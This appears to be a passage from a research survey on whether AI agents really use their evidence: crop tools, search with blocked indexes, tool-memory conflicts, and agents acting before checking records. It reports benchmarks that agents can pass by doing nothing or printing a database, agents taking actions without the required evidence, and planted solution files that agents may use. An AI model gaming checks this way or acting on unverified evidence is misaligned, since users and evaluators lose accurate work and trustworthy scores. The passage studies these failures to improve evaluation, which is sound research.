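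Yuan and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point. One was rewarded only for correct answers. The other was also rewarded for cropping the right region, and in half of its training attempts the original photograph was removed after the first successful crop, so the crop was no longer redundant. The second model had higher observation dependence (69.0 versus 52.6) and gained more accuracy from tools (3.8 versus 2.0 points, averaged over seven benchmarks). This comes close to the experiment Wang and colleagues called for, but it changed both the reward and the input, so it can't show which change helped. The model rewarded only for correct answers also scored higher than DeepEyes and the three other older systems. Those systems were built on an earlier base model, but the comparison suggests that rewarding only correct answers need not lead to extreme neglect of the crop.

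Zhao and colleagues instead changed which questions the model trained on. Throughout training, they had the current model answer candidate questions with and without the correct crop, and kept the roughly 23% where the crop improved its accuracy by a set margin. They also gave a small bonus for correct answers without the tool on questions the model could already answer reliably without it. The resulting model, FaithTwI, scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, another visual search benchmark, compared with 71.9% for a model trained with neither the selection nor the bonus. A model trained with the bonus but no selection almost stopped cropping.

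They also tested how well models recognize whether the object is in the crop:

| Share of replies (%) | Object absent, model describes it as visible | Object present, model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| FaithTwI without selection and bonus | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| FaithTwI without worked examples | 96.3 | 0.0 |

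The last two rows suggest that most of the improvement came from the roughly 1,000 worked examples FaithTwI learned from before reinforcement learning, rather than from data selection. In the examples that used the crop tool, the model described what each crop showed before choosing its next step, and in some it detected that the object was missing and tried again. Without these examples, FaithTwI described absent objects as visible about as often as DeepEyes did. With them, it recognized most crops correctly even when reinforcement learning rewarded only the answer and its format. The reinforcement learning lasted just 40 steps and used questions about tiny objects, some of them made unanswerable, so the model might stop describing crops accurately after longer training on easier questions.

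## Search and retrieval when the model already has an answer

DeepEyes often had an answer before it zoomed in, because its input already included the whole photograph. A language model that searches the web may likewise have learned the answer in training. If it names the right film after ten searches, it could have found the title on a page, or it could have learned the title in training and used the searches to check it.

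Evaluators measure how much a model can answer from memory with a closed-book baseline, in which they ask it the same questions without documents or tools. The answers in most search benchmarks are names, dates or numbers, so lucky guesses are rare and the closed-book score needs little correction for chance.

### What models can answer without searching

The idea comes from reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) retrained models on data with either the passages or the questions scrambled. On a children's-book dataset that asks for a missing name, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 50.6% with scrambled passages and to 40.8% with scrambled questions. On a dataset of CNN news stories, it fell much further, from 77.8% to 25.6% with scrambled passages and to 38.3% with scrambled questions.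 They suggest that the drop was larger because the names in the CNN dataset were anonymized, so models could not use what they had learned about particular people. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) found that models could also beat chance on language exams without the passage by drawing on world knowledge.

Today's models have far more knowledge to draw on. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 423 questions from four benchmarks, both without tools and with a search engine over a fixed collection of 553 million documents.

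| Accuracy (%), closed-book / with search | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (identify something from obscure clues) | 52.5 / 85.0 | 16.3 / 27.5 | 5.0 / 16.3 |
| Total Recall QA (mostly totals over many items) | 86.8 / 94.1 | 50.0 / 66.2 | 39.7 / 57.4 |
| DeepSearchQA (often complete lists) | 70.4 / 90.1 | 23.9 / 38.0 | 12.7 / 39.4 |
| HotpotQA (combine several facts) | 89.7 / 94.6 | 36.8 / 65.7 | 27.5 / 70.1 |

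GPT-6.1 Sol answered nine in ten HotpotQA questions from memory, and search added only five points. The same search more than doubled Qwen 3.5 9B's score. How much search a benchmark requires can therefore vary greatly between models.

Memorizing the original questions can't fully explain these closed-book scores. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues reworded or narrowed 60 of the 204 HotpotQA questions. Even if GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 144 unchanged questions correctly, it must also have answered at least 39 of the changed ones correctly to reach 89.7%. But the changes were small, and the scores don't show whether the model recalled the answers or inferred them.

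Researchers also use closed-book tests to design experiments. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used one to choose the model that would write answers from documents a search agent had collected. Without documents, DeepSeek answered 36.65% of 3,869 questions exactly right and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. The study used Qwen3-32B so that the model's own knowledge would hide less of the difference between search agents. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead trained models on anonymized text so that they would learn few facts. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.8% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for one trained normally.

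### Searching an index that lacks the answer

A closed-book score doesn't show what an agent does with the pages it retrieves, so the experiments in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) also sabotaged the search. They first tested models with and without tools on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long web browsing, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% and 69.8%. The two models have similar scores with search, but MiniMax M2.5 could reach 61% of its score from memory and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 29%.

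The researchers then used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with its own document collection and labels for the documents that support each answer. They deleted all the supporting documents from the search index but kept the irrelevant ones and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual, but nothing they retrieved supported the correct answer.

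| Questions solved in at least one of four attempts (%) | No search | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |

Searching lowered the agents' average from 26.1% to 6.2%, so they did not ignore what they retrieved. If they had, the two columns would be about equal. Suppose an agent correctly suspects one school, but the search returns a page about another that fits most of the clues. The agent may switch to the other school, or drop its own candidate because no page confirms it.

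However, the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt told them to cross-check credible sources, avoid unsupported speculation and answer once they had enough information. An agent that searched, found nothing and admitted it would score zero, just like one that was misled by a hard negative. Some of the lost answers may therefore reflect proper caution rather than distraction. A fairer comparison would give the same instruction to guess in both conditions, and add a third in which the search returns nothing. If scores recovered in that third condition, the retrieved documents would be the cause of the drop.

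Search can also make a model hold on to a wrong idea. *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, reports that models with search sometimes scored below models without it because searching reinforced their initial hypothesis. The agents in the blocked test seem to have had the opposite problem, since many lost a correct answer they could give without searching.

*LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each of the agents' search queries first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries contained information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. This share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds in only 25% to 32% of cases.

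They conclude that agents mostly guess an answer and then look for confirmation, which they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. The query counts are weak evidence of a fault, because guessing and checking is a normal way to search. An agent that combines two retrieved facts into a new idea would also seem to have come up with the idea on its own. The low rate of evidence use is more worrying, though some of the unused evidence may have repeated what the agent already knew.

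### Questions about the last 90 days

As a remedy, the same paper proposes asking about things the models can't have learned. Each of the 335 questions in the LiveBrowseComp benchmark depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The subjects include minor films, sports results and software flaws. Reviewers dropped any question that a solver could answer from older pages.

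On the new questions, all 11 models scored below 2% without tools. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on average over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Each model's score was 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. People who could only use web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder for someone who has to look everything up. But all the models used the same search service, and poor coverage of recent, obscure pages could account for part of the drop.

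The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was still 0.74, so the paper's further conclusion that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance is too strong. DeepSeek v3.2 moved the most, from last of the 11 models on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The low closed-book score is also temporary, since later models may train on pages about the same events.

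### When a tool contradicts the model's memory

Knowledge-conflict tests control what the agent finds, whereas blocked search only removes the right answer from the index. The evaluator records the model's own answer, supplies a document or tool output that disagrees with it, and counts how often the model follows each.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked for conflicts that arise naturally. They gave seven models questions from mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests. Each model answered once using only its memory and once using only tools, and they counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The table shows five of the models.

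| Share of all questions (%) | Answers conflict | Only the tool-based answer right | Only the memory-based answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |

When GPT-4o's answer from memory conflicted with its tool-based answer and only one was right, it was usually the tool-based one. Groq-Llama-3 8B answered 49% of the questions correctly from memory but only 12% with tools, so its conflicts probably come from using the tools badly, such as passing them the wrong inputs, rather than from gaps in its memory.

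Cheng and colleagues then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to settle the conflict. GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at choosing the right source. By their measures, it chose the tool in 41.7% of cases where its memory was right, and its memory in 41.9% of cases where the tool was right.

In this design the model operates the tools itself, so the experimenters don't control whether a tool's answer is correct. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) fixed both the tool call and its result. They collected 542 short-answer factual questions and asked each model for its best guess from memory. Then they asked again after adding a completed tool call to the conversation, which had returned the right answer, a plausible wrong one, an error message or nothing. Because they knew whether the model's memory and the tool were each right, they could tell when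 trusting the tool helped and when it did harm.

| Share of eligible cases (%) | Kept its own right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool when its own answer was wrong | Followed a wrong tool when its own answer was wrong | Declined to answer after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 80.6 |
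| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (one run) | 21 | 96 | 85 | 44 |

The models mostly repeated whatever the tool returned. When the model's own answer was wrong (second and third columns), whether the tool's answer was true or false made a difference of only 6 to 15 points. Gemma-2-9B nearly always declined to answer after an error message, but it rarely rejected a false result that looked normal.

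The models may have had little confidence in some of the answers they gave up, because the closed-book prompt required a guess. Two annotators read 120 responses that had followed a wrong tool output, and none mentioned a conflict with the model's earlier answer. The required answer format may have discouraged such comments, but a user who saw only these responses would not have known about the conflict.

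These are all fairly small open models, and their ranking changed with the wording of the instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its right answers most often under one wording and least often under another, so the table is better evidence of the general tendency than of which model is best.

### The same claim as a tool result and as a passage

Varlamov and colleagues also presented the same information as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then followed false information 11 points less often and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 35 points less often, while the other three models showed no clear difference. Llama and Qwen also followed true information less often, by 12 and 25 points respectively. The passage format made Llama less likely to follow information whether or not it was true, while Qwen also became somewhat better at telling true from false.

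A newer and larger model gave mixed results. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) planted a wrong color code for an invented item in the conversation, then asked Claude Opus 5 for the code, with the option to abstain. In the first experiment, the model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24.

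In a third experiment, Bronder announced both a tool result and a plain-text record at the start and placed them together in the final message. Claude Opus 5 now adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result, and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. So the tool format does not explain why the model accepted the claim here. The instruction to inspect both records probably made each look like an intended source.

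These trials don't test a conflict with memory, because the model could not have known the code of an invented item. Following the only record is also a reasonable way to answer a lookup question. But a note in the tool result saying that nobody had checked the claim should have made some difference, and in the first experiment it didn't make the model more careful where caution was needed. With the note, Claude Opus 5 still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was right, it chose the recorded code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the note.

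*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models also challenge a false statement less often when the prompt attributes it to a textbook rather than a friend. Some of that difference is justified, because textbooks are usually more reliable.

### When a document deserves to be disregarded

A model that keeps its own answer despite a contrary document may have weighed the document and rejected it, or never used it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of a retrieved page claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" is right, but its answer doesn't show whether it considered the page. When they planted common misconceptions like this one in the retrieved text, a standard retrieval system answered 15.0% of questions correctly.

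False documents can be better than none. In another of their tests, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 44.7% without documents and 63.0% with documents altered to mislead it, presumably because much of the text was still useful. Instructing the model to override the documents when they conflict with established facts raised the score to 73.5%.

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for deciding which source to trust. Let $C$ mean that the document is right and $M$ that the model's memory is right. The two disagree, so at most one of them is right. Let $E$ be whatever else bears on the choice, such as the details on the page or how consistently the model gives its own answer. Then

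$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(E)$:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid M)}.$$

The posterior odds that the document is right rather than memory equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds reflect how reliable the two sources usually are when they disagree. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the further evidence is if the document is right than if memory is right.

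If documents of this kind are right with probability $p$, the model's memory is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the prior odds are

$$\frac{P(C)}{P(M)} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{(1-p)\,q}.$$

They favor the document exactly when $p$ is greater than $q$.

Suppose a model answers from memory that a bridge opened in 1932, and its answers about such dates are right 80% of the time. A page gives the year as 1937. If the page is from an official register that is right 99% of the time, the odds for 1937 are $0.99 \times 0.2$ to $0.01 \times 0.8$, or about 25 to 1. If it is from a forum that is right 60% of the time, the odds for 1937 are $0.6 \times 0.2$ to $0.4 \times 0.8$, or 3 to 8, and the model should keep 1932.

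Now suppose the forum post includes a scan of the program from the opening ceremony. If 40% of correct posts have such a scan but only 5% of wrong ones do, the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds become $\tfrac{3}{8} \times 8 = 3$, or 3 to 1 for 1937, so the model should change its answer.

An agent that ignores every page and an agent that weighs its sources would both answer 1932 after reading the plain forum post. To tell them apart, an evaluator can attribute the post's claim of 1937 to the official register and run the agent again. Only an agent that weighs its sources will switch to 1937. A test of whether an agent uses evidence should therefore include a source that the agent has good reason to believe.

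The MemToC results also look better under this rule. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers were right on 162 of 540 questions, or 30%. Without other information, it should follow any tool that is right more than 30% of the time. Deferring to the tool is a sensible default for this model, but it is wrong to defer almost as readily on the questions it can answer. Groq-Llama-3 8B's tool-based answers were right 12% of the time and its answers from memory 49%, so it should usually answer from memory.

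Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed preference works everywhere. They score a system by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is right, a system with a fixed policy has an expected score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0),$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when all the documents are right and $S(0)$ its score when all are wrong. With ordinary prompting, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7 on right documents and −19.1 on wrong ones. By the formula, it would do better to say nothing if fewer than about 26% of the documents were right.

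The size of the disagreement between the model's own answer and the document doesn't help to choose between them. AdaCAD, a method for selecting a model's words, gives the document more weight the more the document shifts the model's predictions. Pham and Tran found that on wrong documents this weight was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367). When the model could answer a question by itself but was given a wrong document, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for ordinary prompting. The dependence measure defined at the start doesn't help to choose between the model's answer and the document either.

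Their system estimates how reliable the model's knowledge is, partly by checking whether the model repeats a fact over six attempts, and lets the user set $\pi$. With Qwen3.5-35B it scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. But the researchers had set $\pi$ to the true share of correct documents, which a real user would have to estimate. On questions about housing law, where the model was wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary prompting.

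In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) also give the model an estimate of whether it can answer by itself, along with scores for the document's relevance and consistency. They report that misleading documents overrode the model's right answers 29.3 points less often than with ordinary prompting. In Pham and Tran's tests, however, the method scored 17.0 and ordinary prompting scored 27.5, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of documents.

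Training a model to resist false tool results can also make it less likely to follow correct ones. Varlamov and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of choosing correctly between its own answer and the tool's. The model then kept its own correct answer in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%, but followed correct tool results in only 57.9%, down from 86.0%. Gemma-2-9B improved on both measures after the same training. An evaluator who tested only with false results would have preferred the Mistral model.

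An agent that can look for more evidence doesn't have to rely on those odds. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable tool for checking the color codes. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code.

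## Tool-using agents that act without the required evidence

A user can still check a wrong date from a search agent, but an agent that refunds a charge, cancels an order or sends a document has already acted by the time anyone reads its report. Evaluators usually score such agents by comparing the final database with the one a correct run would leave. An agent can pass without looking at the records that justify the change, and on some benchmarks without doing anything.

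### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognize this and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than an agent that does nothing would pass.

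The do-nothing score is an extreme kind of blind score, because the agent uses no input. But it can't simply replace chance in the retention formula, because a working agent may fail an impossible task by making a change it should have refused. Reporting possible and impossible tasks separately would be clearer. The do-nothing agent would then score 0% on the possible tasks and 100% on the impossible ones.

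Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers find such problems. It covers whether only an agent with the relevant ability can complete a task, and whether a pass means that the agent completed it. τ-bench's impossible tasks violate one item, which requires a target state that trivial changes are unlikely to reach. Another item concerns agents that list every possible answer. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, τ-bench only searches the reply for text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven and with the scoring in seven. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that other researchers identified dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench and corrected them in a new version, τ-Bench Verified.

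A fixed script is another crude baseline. On ComtradeBench, agents download trade records from a simulated service that returns errors and duplicates, then submit a clean copy. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5. The script did this well partly because the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step, already retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. The scoring program also checked the form of a submission but not its contents. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones.

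The researchers then left these steps to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Neither change alone separated the models. The zeros may exaggerate the weaker models' trouble with errors and duplicates, because each model also had to write out the whole set of records.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that simulates 35 services, such as Gmail and Stripe, and satisfies 28 of the 33 checklist items that apply to it. The reference solutions to 389 of its 396 public tasks change a database, so an agent that does nothing should fail at least those tasks.

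Some of these tasks leave out a fact that only the user knows, and a simulated user supplies it if the agent asks. In one, a bakery's customer adds bread rolls and croissants to an order, but the request omits the quantities. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded one of each without asking, although the customer wanted 6 rolls and 24 croissants. In a different harness, the same model asked first and got the order right.

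In 29.5% of attempts on the 100 tasks designed around such a missing fact, the agent never consulted the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the attempts in which the user replied. The 4.7% is close to a blind score, and it is low because agents seldom guess a detail like 24 croissants correctly. The comparison isn't controlled, since the agents decided when to ask. Consultation rates ranged from 47.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96.2% for GPT-6 Astra, so the two groups contain different mixes of models.

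### Checking that the evidence came first

Scoring the outcome catches an agent that gets the number of croissants wrong, but not one that issues a correct refund without checking the charge. Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench to detect actions taken without the required evidence. The benchmark has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control.

Each case specifies which facts an agent must establish before each action. While the agent works, a program keeps an evidence ledger, which records each fact the agent has obtained, where it came from and what it describes. If $R(a)$ is the set of requirements for action $a$, then

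$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in R(a) \text{ is established before } a.$$

Suppose the agent has to refund charge C2 but looks up charge C1 and finds an amount of \$49.99. That lookup doesn't establish the amount of C2, even if the two charges are equal. Similarly, if the customer's notification must include the identifier that the refund returns, the agent can only send the notification after the refund.

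The program applies these rules without using a language model as a judge. Reviewers independently judged 300 of the actions it had assessed and disagreed with 3 of its 150 acceptances and 2 of its 150 rejections.

In the static part of SafeActBench, the agent judges whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the interactive parts, it must look up the records itself. It should then decline to act, take one action or carry out several linked actions, depending on the case. The table gives results for five models, each in the harness associated with its family.

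| % | Judged a proposed action correctly | Investigated fully and declined to act | Took one correct, supported action | Acted too early (share of single-action runs with an action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 37.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 66.9 |

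When these agents completed the required investigation before acting, they succeeded in at least 97% of single-action runs. Most of their failures therefore came from acting too soon or never acting. An early action may still have been the right one. The second column also counts a run as a failure if the agent stops without finishing its investigation, even though it changed nothing.

The static cases differ from the interactive ones, so Lin and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on the same 100 single-action cases. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a shared harness, Inspect, and GLM-5.2 in both Inspect and its own harness, ZCode. These three combinations judged 95% to 99% of the proposed actions correctly when given all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases interactively. Every proposed action in the static test was valid, so an agent that approved everything would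 have scored 100%. However, all three combinations also rejected all 24 additional proposals with wrong details.

A more balanced control suggests that looking up the evidence is only part of the difficulty. It had equal numbers of actions to allow, block and defer, and the agent received the proposed action in both conditions. The static advantage fell from 43 to 11 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect and from 66 to 13 points for GLM-5.2 in ZCode. GLM-5.2 in Inspect did 10 points better interactively, partly because it gave 23 invalid answers in the static test and only one in the interactive test. The control scored only the decision, whereas the original interactive test also required a complete investigation and an exactly correct action. Much of the original gap probably comes from these extra requirements.

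The harness also affects how an agent fails. On the single-action cases, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of all runs in ZCode and 29% in Inspect. But it took no action in 37% of runs in Inspect, compared with 1% in ZCode, so its overall failure rate hardly changed.

### Withholding or contradicting a record

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents would act differently without a particular record. They altered 43 single-action cases and ran three agents on them, each in its own harness: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. In one version of each case, they made a decisive record unavailable. For 22 of the cases, they also made a version in which a changed field ruled out the action. Because the records were fictional, the agents had no remembered answer to rely on, as they would when a tool's output conflicts with a model's memory.

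Withholding the record reduced how often the agents acted by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, depending on the agent, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs without it. Contradicting a field reduced action by 54.5 to 70.0 points. The agents' behavior therefore depends on the records, but in about half the cases they acted whether or not the decisive record was available.

Contradicting the record had a larger effect than removing it, but only about half the cases had a contradicted version, so this doesn't establish that agents handle conflicting evidence better than missing evidence. In Inspect, the difference was less clear on the cases that had both versions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 5 of 20 cases whether the record was missing or contradicted, and GLM-5.2 acted in 5 of 22 when it was missing and 6 of 22 when it was contradicted.

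Many agents seem to have searched for the missing record before acting without it. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it had called the affected tool at some point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average number of calls to that tool rose from 1.12 to 2.57 per run. These counts don't show whether the agents requested the exact record or noticed it was missing before they acted.

Lin and colleagues then kept the record unavailable and varied what else the agent received. In the evidence-package condition, they gave the agent the relevant tool responses directly. In the requester-claim condition, the requester said that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory.

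| Runs with an action, out of 43 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Evidence package supplied | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester vouches for the record | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Request made to sound urgent | 18 | 18 | 23 (of 42) |
| Warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

The evidence package makes it less likely that poor searching explains all the unsupported actions, because the agents still acted in 13 to 18 cases when it gave them the relevant responses. They may have acted somewhat less often with the package, but only Qwen3.8-Flash's drop was clearly larger than chance variation. When the researchers added irrelevant records to the package, the agents made about one more lookup per run, with no clear change in how often they acted.

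All three agents acted much less often when the requester vouched for the missing record, which is surprising because reassurance might be expected to encourage action. Perhaps the claim drew their attention to the missing record, or the unsupported assurance made them suspicious. An evaluator could test which explanation is right by mentioning the record without vouching for it. The general warning had no clear effect, so telling an agent that missing evidence matters may be less useful than naming the missing item.

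Lin and colleagues don't infer from these results what the agents relied on internally. The interventions measure how changes in the evidence affect behavior, and several kinds of reasoning could produce the same behavior. An agent that stops may have understood that a condition was unproven, or the failed lookup may have confused it. Some of GLM-5.2's runs ended in invalid output, which counts as no action but isn't a correct refusal. An agent that acts may have overlooked the missing evidence, or noticed it and decided that the other records were enough.

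### Solutions that agents see and don't use

The experiments in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* added evidence instead of removing it. The researchers placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it, then measured how often the agent saw the solution and how often it did anything with it. In SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks), the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as managing emails and calendars, it was an extra command that, according to the help text, "returns the complete solution to this task".

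| Saw the solution / used it (% of runs) | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

An agent counts as having used the solution if it ran a command referring to it, even just to read the file. With the solution available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench but only by 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

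The researchers say the agents lack environmental curiosity, the ability to notice and investigate something unexpected but relevant. But an agent might also leave a solution alone because using it looks like cheating, because it suspects a trap, or because it considers the command irrelevant. Some users would prefer an agent that doesn't open an answer file.

The main evidence against deliberate avoidance comes from the language-model judge described earlier, which read the agents' reasoning after each discovery. It found no run in which an agent rejected the solution as a suspected trap. It found a stated preference for solving the task independently in at most 4.9% of the runs where an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 78.3% of such runs, and GLM-4.7 never mentioned it in 99.6%.

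This is good evidence against open suspicion but weaker evidence about relevance. The judge had no category for agents that considered the solution irrelevant, so it could have put those runs under "acknowledged without investigation", which contained 44.6% of gpt-oss-120b's unused discoveries on Terminal-Bench. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among apps such as Gmail and Spotify, then moved on to the phone app because the task was to send a message. It may have mistaken "solution" for another app. The judge also couldn't detect reasons that an agent didn't write down.

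Other controls changed the solution's file name to test whether it put agents off. A more ordinary name made little difference on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5% of runs when it was named "README.md" and 37.1% when it was named "solution.sh". On SWE-Bench, use was 7.0% with an instruction to read it first in the file name, compared with 8.4% for "SOLUTION.sh" in the same setup.

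The researchers also tested whether the agent could use the solution when prompted. On Terminal-Bench, they sent gpt-oss-120b a message when it discovered the solution, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. When the researchers told it in the task to find and run the file, use reached 95.0% and success rose from 55.9% to 81.7%. The agent could therefore use the solution, and did so when told. The direct instruction also gave it permission, so this result can't rule out that the agent was reluctant to use the solution without permission. The milder message is more informative because it increased use without mentioning the file.

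Given the results of these controls, deliberate avoidance is unlikely on Terminal-Bench. The evidence is less complete for AppWorld, where the gap is largest, because the researchers didn't run the file-name and prompting controls there.

### Tools, reasoning effort and fine-tuning

On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution less often when the researchers gave it a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line. In the Terminus harness, use fell from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs, while the success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9%. In the SWE-agent harness, use fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. The researchers suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing instead of examining its surroundings first.

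This result is an exception to the paper's statement that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best on the ordinary benchmarks. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved only 5.8% of the ordinary SWE-Bench tasks without the editor and 50.8% with it. The statement does hold for the prompts tested on Terminal-Bench, where asking the agent to explore and to investigate every file it found raised use of the solution from 23.1% to 37.1% and success on the ordinary tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%. The Terminal-Bench results in the table already include this instruction, so agents ignored many of the solutions they found even after being told to investigate every file.

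More reasoning also helped on two of the benchmarks. As gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.1% to 27.9% to 37.1%. Among the runs where it saw a solution, use rose from 18% to 46%, so finding more solutions doesn't explain the whole increase. On SWE-Bench, overall use rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, it stayed at or near zero at every level.

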